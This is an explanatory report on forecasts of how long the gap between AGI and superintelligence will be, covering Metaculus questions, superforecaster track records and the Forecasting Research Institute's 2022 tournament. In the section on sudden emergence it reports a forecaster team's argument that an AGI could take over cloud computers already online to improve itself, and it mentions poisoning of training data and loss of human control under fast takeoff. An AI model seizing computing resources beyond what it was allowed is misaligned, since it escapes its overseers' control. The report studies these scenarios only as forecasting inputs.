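# What forecasters and superforecasters expect between AGI and superintelligence

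## The question, the forecasters and the ways to measure the gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across many tasks. Superintelligence is an AI that equals or surpasses the best humans in every domain. Researchers disagree about when either will arrive and about the gap, meaning the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Takeoff speed is a broader term for how fast AI ability, or its effect on the world, grows once AI reaches about human level. The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users to estimate the gap in months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs tournaments and expert panels, asks about related matters such as economic growth, so its results are only indirect evidence about the gap.

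Neither AGI nor superintelligence has one settled definition, so a forecast of the gap between them means little unless the reader knows which definitions it uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which is a higher bar than matching the best humans. Definitions of AGI vary even more. One Metaculus question measures the gap from "weak AGI", a single system that passes a short list of language, mathematics and video-game tests.

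Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. In a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. If the gap lasted a few weeks, a legislature could hardly finish its hearings, and laboratories would have to rely on whatever safety methods they had on the first day. A gap of decades would look more like the spread of electricity or computers, with time to notice harms, argue about them and revise the rules. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a short gap is worrying because change would outrun institutions that depend on long deliberation and on trial and error. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges a slow takeoff more likely, though not certain, to go well overall, but points out that AI would have upset the economy, and probably society,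 well before the most dangerous systems appeared.

### A sudden jump or a long climb

In the sudden picture, AI improves AI. People build a system about as good as they are at AI research, that system helps to build a better one, and the better one does the same again, faster. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

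Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. While humans supply the effort, it grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work, effort grows with the system's own intelligence, *I*. If effort is proportional to *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is also proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and growth is linear, even though the system is improving itself. So someone can accept that AI will help to build AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. The dispute is over whether the remaining problems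 get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them.

Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, a human-level system that reads very quickly could learn a great deal from the internet, and a project that had used little hardware could buy much more. Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would already have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Current practice supports this objection at least for reading, since companies train language models on much of the public internet from the start. One reader suggested that a weaker system might be unable to use these resources at all until some ability arrives abruptly, but conceded that this abrupt arrival would then need its own explanation.

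The case for a gradual takeoff rests on the history of science and economic growth. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that takeoff will not happen in days or hours because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* points out that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet its growth rate has been close to two percent in most years. The essay guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year. Over thirty years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but not explosive growth. The essay cannot explain why growth has been so steady, which makes the pattern an unreliable guide to a world in which machines do the research.

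### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the number of months between the first system that meets a definition of AGI and the first that meets a definition of superintelligence. The result depends on both definitions. AI abilities develop unevenly, so the wording of the AGI test can move the starting date by years. AI will pass an easy test sooner, which lengthens the gap. If the test includes a lagging skill, such as robotic dexterity, AI may be far better than people at everything else by the time it passes. The measure also doesn't show how progress is spread over the period. The gap is thirty months whether progress is steady or comes in a leap after twenty-nine flat months, though a regulator would experience the two very differently.

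A second measure is economic growth after AGI. According to AI Impacts, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, around six times the recent pace of the world economy. "Slow" here therefore means far more growth than the economist's half a point, and forecasts may use the word in either sense. FRI's 2022 tournament used a related threshold, explosive growth, meaning a year in which world output is more than 15 percent above the highest earlier year.

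Economic growth can lag far behind AI ability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and argues that the AI part may be too small to notice until just before it dominates. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3 percent. Total growth is still under 6 percent in the sixth year but about 30 percent in the tenth. An observer with only the total output figures would report a sudden break, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. A superintelligence could also exist in a laboratory for months without affecting world output.

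The third measure is the speed-up of AI research. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests timing the passage from AI that can triple research labour to AI that outperforms the top human scientists. This measure comes closest to the mechanism behind a sudden takeoff, but it is the hardest to observe. It requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and AI companies hold most of the relevant records. Tripling research labour also would not triple progress if researchers had to wait for computing power to run experiments. The end point covers only science, so an AI could reach it and still fall short of the best humans in some other domain.

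### Who makes the forecasts

The label "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Over four years, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). The questions included whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011, and whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Each year it put the top 2 percent of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams.

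IARPA scored answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, reported that five teams of twelve superforecasters each beat IARPA's fourth-year goals in the second year. As a group, the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average the following year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that about 70 percent of them kept their status from one year to the next, and that their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than ordinary forecasters' at 100 days.

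The evidence that forecasters have real skill comes from short-run questions, mainly about geopolitics and economics. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that they provide little evidence about accuracy over ten years or more. Tetlock has written that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious".

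Tetlock has since found a partial exception. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no early advantage. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Forecasters of superintelligence lack that advantage, because its arrival has no base rate and may not be slow. A superforecaster's record is a reason to consider their forecast on this subject, but little more than that. An AI expert may know the technology well and still have no scored record.

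Tetlock co-founded FRI, which has devoted much of its work to overcoming this limit. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that the first tournaments worked well for short-run events that anyone can verify but poorly for extreme risks that may take decades to settle. The paper proposed reciprocal scoring, which randomly splits elite forecasters into teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. This gives feedback in days, but teams can score well by sharing a mistake, so the paper treats the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring. FRI then ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has run a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since November 2025.

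Metaculus is more open, since anyone can sign up and forecast. Users don't stake money but compete for rankings, medals and some cash prizes. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports good calibration, meaning that events the crowd rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration can only be measured on questions with known answers, and the gap question doesn't have one yet.

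A community prediction usually appears as a median with two quartiles, and the median alone leaves out most of the distribution. In July 2025, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a median of 29.9 months, with quartiles at 8.15 and 120. The crowd therefore gave even odds to a gap shorter or longer than about two and a half years, a one in four chance to a gap under about eight months, and a one in four chance to a gap of more than ten years. It put 12.1 percent of the probability beyond 600 months, or fifty years.

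### The expert baseline of 2012 and 2013

In opinion surveys, by contrast, each person gives a probability or a date, and the median is the middle answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016) report medians of this kind in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known early survey on the gap. They sent the survey to 549 people, and 170 answered. They avoided the term AGI because they expected it to put some respondents off, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that matches or beats the typical human in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. They then assumed that HLMI exists and gave the chances that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years.

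| Group | Replies | HLMI: 10% / 50% / 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% | 50% |
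| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The survey's headline finding was that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is a fair summary of the pooled sample, which gave it a 75 percent chance, but the most-cited researchers gave it only 50 percent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that just 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts by citations, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees were the most willing to reply and, as the table shows, the most confident that the gap would be short.

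People who thought the subject silly may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused in writing, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three are too few to support a conclusion.

The two time limits also allow a rough check on how respondents expected the chance of superintelligence to be spread over time. If superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in every two-year period after HLMI, the formula that Tetlock and colleagues give for cumulative risk, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, turns a 10 percent chance in the first period into 79 percent after fifteen periods, close to the 75 percent that the pooled respondents gave. The fit is closer for the AGI conferences (91 percent against 90) and the Greek association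 (54 against 55), fairly close for the most-cited authors (54 against 50), and far off only for the philosophy conference (79 against 60). These are medians of separate answers, so they show little about any one person, but they seem to fit a steady chance over decades, with no jump just after HLMI.

On the same assumption, the pooled sample gives a 50% chance of superintelligence within about 13 years of HLMI, and the most-cited authors within about 27. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the 50% point at two and a half years, even though they were counting from weak AGI, a lower bar that should, if anything, make the gap longer.

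## Metaculus on the months from weak AGI to superintelligence, 2020 to 2026

Metaculus users have written two questions about the gap. In May 2020 Matthew Barnett asked how many months would pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent "oracle", Bostrom's term for a system that only answers questions and so needs no robots or other means of acting in the world. In December 2021 a user called casens asked the same about the first superintelligent AI. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and under Metaculus's rules the count of months had not begun.

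### Where the clock starts and stops

The starting point comes from an older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), which requires one system to pass four tests. It must pass a text-based Turing test that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award. It must score 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

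This is a low bar. The criteria, which the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in part in his notes, describe the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. A single system must pass all of them and be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, which excludes a bundle of specialised programs. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted all the tests except the Atari game as met by February 2026: the Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. These were three different models, so strictly nobody had shown one system passing all three tests. Still, it would be odd to think that the best models of 2026 fall short of weak AGI in any sense that matters for a superintelligence forecast.

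Matuschak had already judged GPT-4 "almost there", and thought the main obstacle was that it ran too slowly to play Montezuma's Revenge in real time. AI companies have little commercial reason to fix that. The starting date may therefore depend more on when somebody runs the test than on the state of AI.

The question's endpoint is very demanding. A superintelligent AI, as casens defines it, can perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The examples include Nobel-level discoveries, psychotherapy, original art, cooking, AI design and top-level professional sport. The AI may do these things itself or design sub-agents to do them, such as one robot that beats professional football players and another that outperforms the best brain surgeons. It needn't have every skill in advance if it can learn or invent any given one in under seven days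 with ordinary access to the internet and computing power.

The seven-day rule makes the criteria somewhat easier to meet than they first appear, since an AI could qualify before anyone had built a robot footballer. It also makes the question hard to settle. If an AI produced a convincing design for such a robot but no factory could build it within a week, Metaculus's moderators would have to decide whether the AI qualified.

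### The answers so far

The table gives medians in months, with quartiles in brackets. A dash means that no figure is available for that date.

| Date | Months to superintelligent AI | Forecasters | Months to superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.5–119) |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | 320 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.0–159) |
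| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | 357 | – |

Most of the fall in the median for superintelligent AI came between Metaculus' snapshots of November 2024 and July 2025, when it dropped by a year. Since then it has fluctuated between 28 and 33 months. The oracle median rose slightly, from about 19 months in early 2025 to 22.4 in October 2025. Over the two years in the table, AI went from struggling with research mathematics to proving famous conjectures. A reader might expect that progress to have shortened the forecasts more.

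Metaculus's date questions count against the explanation that progress brings weak AGI and superintelligence closer by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. In October 2025 the median date was October 17, 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for Metaculus's stricter "general AI", 68 months later. In the second half of 2026 the medians were September 3, 2027 and November 8, 2030, 38 months apart. The gap between these two milestones therefore shrank by about 30 months, while the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence shrank by fewer than five months over the same period.

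Robotics might also be holding the median up, but the oracle forecast doesn't support that explanation. casens's definition requires physical skill, and a model that proves theorems is no closer to playing football. An oracle has no body, so if robotics were the reason, the oracle forecast should have fallen while the other one stayed put. It rose instead, though the rise could be noise because few people answer the oracle question (Metaculus counted 231 in late 2024 and 240 a year later).

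The delay in reaching weak AGI should also have lowered the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a median date for weak AGI a little over two years away, around mid-2025. That date passed without a qualifying system. A Metaculus page from about June 2026 gave a median of June 23, 2028, which later moved to September 2027. If an Atari game requirement delays weak AGI while everything else improves, superintelligence should follow it sooner. This reasoning may partly explain the fall in the median gap from 42 months to 28, though the data don't show this directly.

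The most likely explanation is that few people are looking at the question. Casens's question had 47 comments in November 2024, 49 in October 2025 and 51 in the second half of 2026. The weak AGI question gained more than a hundred comments between the last two dates. Comments are a crude sign of activity, since people can revise a forecast without writing one. But four new comments in almost two years, during the period when AI advanced fastest, suggest that many of the forecasts are old.

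### The chance of a gap under a year

A simple model turns the quartiles into a probability for a gap of any length. Suppose that the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution. This "lognormal" shape suits a quantity that cannot be negative and might be anything from days to centuries. A normal distribution has its quartiles 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the latest quartiles, 8.45 and 117 months, fix both of its parameters:

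μ = (ln 8.45 + ln 117) / 2 ≈ 3.45

σ = (ln 117 − ln 8.45) / (2 × 0.674) ≈ 1.95

The model's median is e^3.45, or about 31 months, not far from the crowd's actual 28.1. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard deviations above the mean, the chance of a gap shorter than a year is:

Φ((ln 12 − 3.45) / 1.95) = Φ(−0.49) ≈ 31%

The same calculation on the November 2024 quartiles gives 25 percent, so the crowd has moved modestly toward expecting a short gap. The latest figure for a gap under one month is about 4 percent.

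The model does worse at the extremes. In Metaculus' July 2025 snapshot, the crowd put 12.1 percent of its probability above 600 months, compared with only 7 percent under a lognormal fitted to that month's quartiles. The excess probably comes from people who doubt that anything will ever meet casens's definition, since the form has no separate box for "never". The crowd also put 1.2 percent on a gap shorter than a day, roughly forty times the model's figure. Some of those forecasters may expect an overnight intelligence explosion. Others may have noticed that a superintelligence could play Montezuma's Revenge, so if nothing passes the Atari test before superintelligence arrives, the first system to pass it will already be superintelligent and the gap will be about zero.

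So the crowd looks more like several groups with different opinions than one group with a vague opinion. Their forecasts have not converged either. The upper quartile was about 12 times the lower quartile in November 2024 and is about 14 times as large now.

### Superintelligence before general AI?

In late October 2025 the Metaculus medians seemed to contradict each other. They put weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence 32.6 months later, in mid-2030, but general AI only in June 2033. The general AI question has harder tests than the weak AGI one. The first, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with the machine and are told to unmask it. Another is assembling a complicated model car robotically. People can do all of these things, so a superintelligence as casens defines it could do them too, which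 means it cannot arrive three years before general AI.

Much of the contradiction comes from adding medians, which is valid only in special cases. The time to superintelligence is the time to weak AGI plus the gap between them. When both have long right tails, the median of their sum is later than the sum of their medians. The quartiles for weak AGI were about 5 and 67 months from the end of October 2025, and those for the gap were 9.5 and 135 months. If both are lognormal and independent, the median of the total is about 93 months, compared with 56 from adding the medians. That moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to mid-2033, the same as for general AI.

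The two stretches are probably not independent, though. Users on the weak AGI question list delays in connecting data centers to the grid and export controls on memory chips among the factors, and either would slow both stretches. The more closely the two stretches move together, the closer the true median is to the simple sum, and it would equal the sum if they moved together perfectly. Even with full independence, the forecasts leave hardly any time between general AI and superintelligence. The arithmetic may explain most of the three years, but probably not all of them.

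The two questions also drew different crowds, with about 1,800 people forecasting general AI and 332 forecasting the gap. Someone who estimates the months to superintelligence probably thinks it a real possibility, and may well expect general AI before 2033 too. Metaculus doesn't require a user to answer both questions, or to answer them consistently.

Differences in criteria are only a limited explanation, since superintelligence has the higher bar on every skill. They could still matter because somebody must test a general AI, including on the model car task, and announce the result, whereas casens's wording for superintelligence depends on what the AI could do within a week. A superintelligence might therefore exist before anybody had tested a general AI and announced the result. Forecasters may also respond to a question's title without reading the detailed criteria. *Forecasting AGI*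 compares Metaculus with Manifold, a rival site where one question describes AGI as able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and suggests that differing criteria may explain the differing dates. It finds Manifold's wording more subjective but closer to what people mean by AGI.

By the second half of 2026 the puzzle had mostly gone away. Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the new median for general AI, and adding medians can easily produce a gap of that size. The change came almost entirely from the general AI forecast, which had the larger and more active crowd.

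### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters have weak incentives to be accurate on these questions. Casens's question closes in 2150, with a scheduled resolution date in 2200, and Metaculus gives the oracle question until 2300. Superintelligence could settle either one much sooner, but points on a hobby site would probably matter little to forecasters by then. Metaculus also awards a "spot score", which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. For casens's question, that was December 31, 2021, the day after it opened, so later revisions can't improve that score.

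Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. If Metaculus forecasters share this bias, their date for superintelligence is probably too late. Whether their gap is also too long depends on how far off their weak AGI date is, and that date could prove too early or too late because the Atari test is still outstanding.

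The length of the gap also depends on what counts as AGI. Matuschak called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". If the count starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, it reaches 45 months by December 2026. That is longer than every median in the table, and no AI yet meets casens's definition. This doesn't refute the Metaculus forecasters, who were answering about a later start. But a figure like "28 months from AGI to superintelligence" is unclear without the definition of AGI it uses.

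The argument for using the numbers anyway is that nothing better measures the same thing. Müller and Bostrom surveyed their respondents once, more than a decade ago, and asked for probabilities over two fixed periods. Metaculus provides a full distribution and dates its changes, and the site's users are well calibrated on questions that have closed. The width of that distribution seems to be its most dependable part. While the median has changed, the lower quartile has stayed between 8 and 12 months and the upper quartile between about 10 and 12 years. Under the lognormal fitted above, a plan that works only for a gap of two to three years leaves out about nine tenths of the probability.

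### Growth as a cross-check

Other Metaculus questions concern the economy. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in a single year. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave this a 57 percent chance. Six months later the forecast was unchanged, with 222 forecasters.

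That looks like a slight lean toward a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast on a related question. Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked for the chance of any four-year doubling before 2050, and 92 forecasters said 43 percent. A four-year doubling that happens by then and also comes before a one-year doubling cannot be more likely than that, so it cannot have a 57 percent chance. Perhaps the first group took very fast growth for granted and considered only which doubling would come first, or perhaps the two groups disagree.

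The forecasts for the years just after AGI are no more consistent. In 2026, 35 forecasters expected the world economy to be growing 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, with an upper quartile of 11.6 percent. At 7.4 percent, the economy takes almost ten years to double. Yet in late 2024, the median forecast on another Metaculus question was that the first year of 25 percent growth would come within about three and a half years of AGI. Groups this small can differ by chance, but a threefold difference in growth rates suggests that Metaculus forecasters have no settled view of what superintelligence would do to the economy if it came within a few years of weak AGI.

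## The 2022 tournament, the follow-up on its disagreement, and its first scores

From June to October 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together forecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. FRI asked them when advanced AI would arrive, whether the world economy would grow explosively and whether AI would cause human extinction, but not how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be. Their answers are indirect evidence about the gap, since someone who expects superintelligence within months of AGI would probably expect the economy to change quickly too.

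The Forecasting Research Institute counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. It swaps the two numbers in some other posts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so 89 must be the number of superforecasters.

### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers, who described four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged the teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, writing about five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions on existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

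FRI paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. FRI also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

A bonus for being right about 2100 would not motivate participants, so for the long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and colleagues had set out that March. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and FRI rewarded the accuracy of those predictions. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people asked to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. But the long-run figures that FRI mainly reports are the participants' own forecasts, which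 carried no reward for accuracy.

XPT participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. This would support the low estimates if reciprocal scores track long-run accuracy, which nobody has shown. The top fifth was also only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss their forecasts.

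### From AGI to explosive growth

The table gives the medians that bear on takeoff. "All experts" includes specialists in other risks.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
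| Explosive growth by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – | 3% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. FRI let Nick Bostrom judge whether AGI existed. Explosive growth meant economic output 15 percent above that of the highest earlier year, so a rebound from a slump would not count. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

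The superforecasters were cautious even about when AGI would arrive. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus forecast for AGI, under its own stricter definition, was 2040, twenty years before the superforecasters' median for advanced AI. The superforecasters also seem to have expected a long wait between an AI that passes the tests and one that Bostrom would call general. A straight line between their probabilities of the second kind of AI by 2050 and by 2100 reaches 50 percent in about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. For all experts, the line reaches 50 percent in about 2056, ten years after their date for advanced AI. These intervals are between two definitions of AGI, not between AGI and superintelligence, but they are consistent with slow progress around human level.

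The growth question says more about what would come after AGI. If explosive growth can't happen without AGI, the chance of explosive growth given AGI is one forecast divided by the other:

P(explosive growth | AGI) = P(explosive growth) / P(AGI)

Superforecasters: 2.75 / 74.8 ≈ 4%

All experts: 19 / 85 ≈ 22%

Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that superforecasters thought AGI very unlikely to cause explosive growth this century, while experts gave it more than a 20% chance. The true figures for both groups would be lower if something short of AGI could also cause explosive growth.

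Timing can explain only part of this. An AGI that arrives in 2095 has little time to transform the economy by 2100, and almost three quarters of the superforecasters' probability for AGI this century falls after 2050. But even if only an AGI before 2050 could lead to explosive growth in time, the ratios would be 2.75 / 20.5, or 13 percent, for superforecasters and 42 percent for experts, so superforecasters would still consider explosive growth unlikely after such an AGI.

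The ratios are only suggestive, because a ratio of medians may not resemble anyone's opinion. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 20, 80 and 90 percent and the chance of explosive growth at 10, 2 and 40 percent. Dividing the median for growth by the median for AGI gives 10/80, or 12.5 percent, but their individual ratios are 50, 2.5 and 44 percent, with a median of 44. The XPT samples were also tiny, with only 12 to 15 experts and about 30 superforecasters answering the AGI question. FRI assigned the shorter-run questions partly at random, so the growth forecasts came from a somewhat different set of people. The AI experts' column is weaker still, because its AGI and growth figures come from five people.

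A survey that FRI ran after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, had larger samples and gave much higher ratios. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13 percent chance and explosive growth by 2070 a 3.8 percent chance, a ratio of 29 percent. Nearly 60 experts gave 25 and 16 percent, a ratio of 64 percent. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. That definition already includes much of the economic effect, so higher ratios are to be expected.

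The survey's growth forecasts also contradict each other. Superforecasters gave explosive growth a 3.8 percent chance by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, and experts gave it 16 percent by 2070 but 10 percent by 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so some respondents must have been careless. If the 2100 figures are right, the ratios for 2070 can be at most 23 percent for superforecasters and 40 percent for experts. The ratios are therefore very uncertain, although the experts' is higher in every version.

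Karger, the organiser in the interview, said someone might expect capable AI without explosive growth because the world could adopt the technology gradually and under regulation. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050.

The superforecasters' views on computing support the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. With some of the superforecasters' own forecasts as inputs, the model gives a 61 percent chance by 2100. The superforecasters might have rejected Cotra's estimates of how much computation such an AI needs, which FRI left unchanged. Or they may have thought that even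 a second Industrial Revolution would leave growth well below 15 percent a year, as the first one did.

The survey results also give some indication of how soon extinction might follow AGI. Asked to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, so they placed two thirds of the risk at least thirty years after AGI. AI experts gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200, placing nearly all of the risk in the first few decades. The question did not specify a cause of extinction, so some of the later risk may be unrelated to AI.

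### Would advanced AI emerge suddenly?

Each XPT team wrote up the main arguments its members had made. Hadshar's summary gives two arguments that advanced AI would emerge suddenly and none that it wouldn't.

One was recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. One team added that an AGI could take over cloud computers already online and find algorithms that get more intelligence out of the same hardware. Another team guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would "soon" yield AI able to start such a loop in research. That range runs from a hundred-thousand-fold increase to a quadrillion-fold one, so it hardly narrows down the date.

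The other argument was that recent progress had been sudden. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. One forecaster thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered models like PaLM and AlphaCode very unlikely by 2022. This is decent evidence that new abilities can appear without much warning as models grow. It's weaker evidence for a short gap, because a result can surprise forecasters without being a jump in the technology, and neither GPT-3 nor PaLM improved itself.

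Some of the teams' arguments about timelines pointed to slower progress. Several forecasters thought deep learning was a dead end and that AGI would need one or more new paradigms. One team expected governments, protesters and criminals to attack AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data, which would slow development and at times reverse it. Such attacks could delay AGI and also lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The need for a breakthrough has a less clear effect on the gap. It would delay AGI, but computing power would accumulate in the meantime, so the breakthrough might then have a very sudden effect.

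Teams that took a fast takeoff seriously thought it would leave few attempts to align AI with human aims and make it hard for people to stay in control. Views on takeoff may therefore explain some of the gap between the 0.38 and 3 percent estimates for extinction. But many of the low estimates rested on the difficulty of killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in uncontacted tribes. Someone who found that argument convincing could expect superintelligence a week after AGI and still give a low estimate.

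### Why so few people changed their minds

Before any discussion, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By the end of the tournament, their estimates were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he put little weight on this change, which might reflect news from those months rather than persuasion.

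Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, wrote that the project's most puzzling scientific question was why rational people with a financial reason to persuade each other had not converged. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The gap between their near and distant forecasts can be read more charitably, since anyone who expects AI to grow exponentially will also expect its early years to look ordinary.

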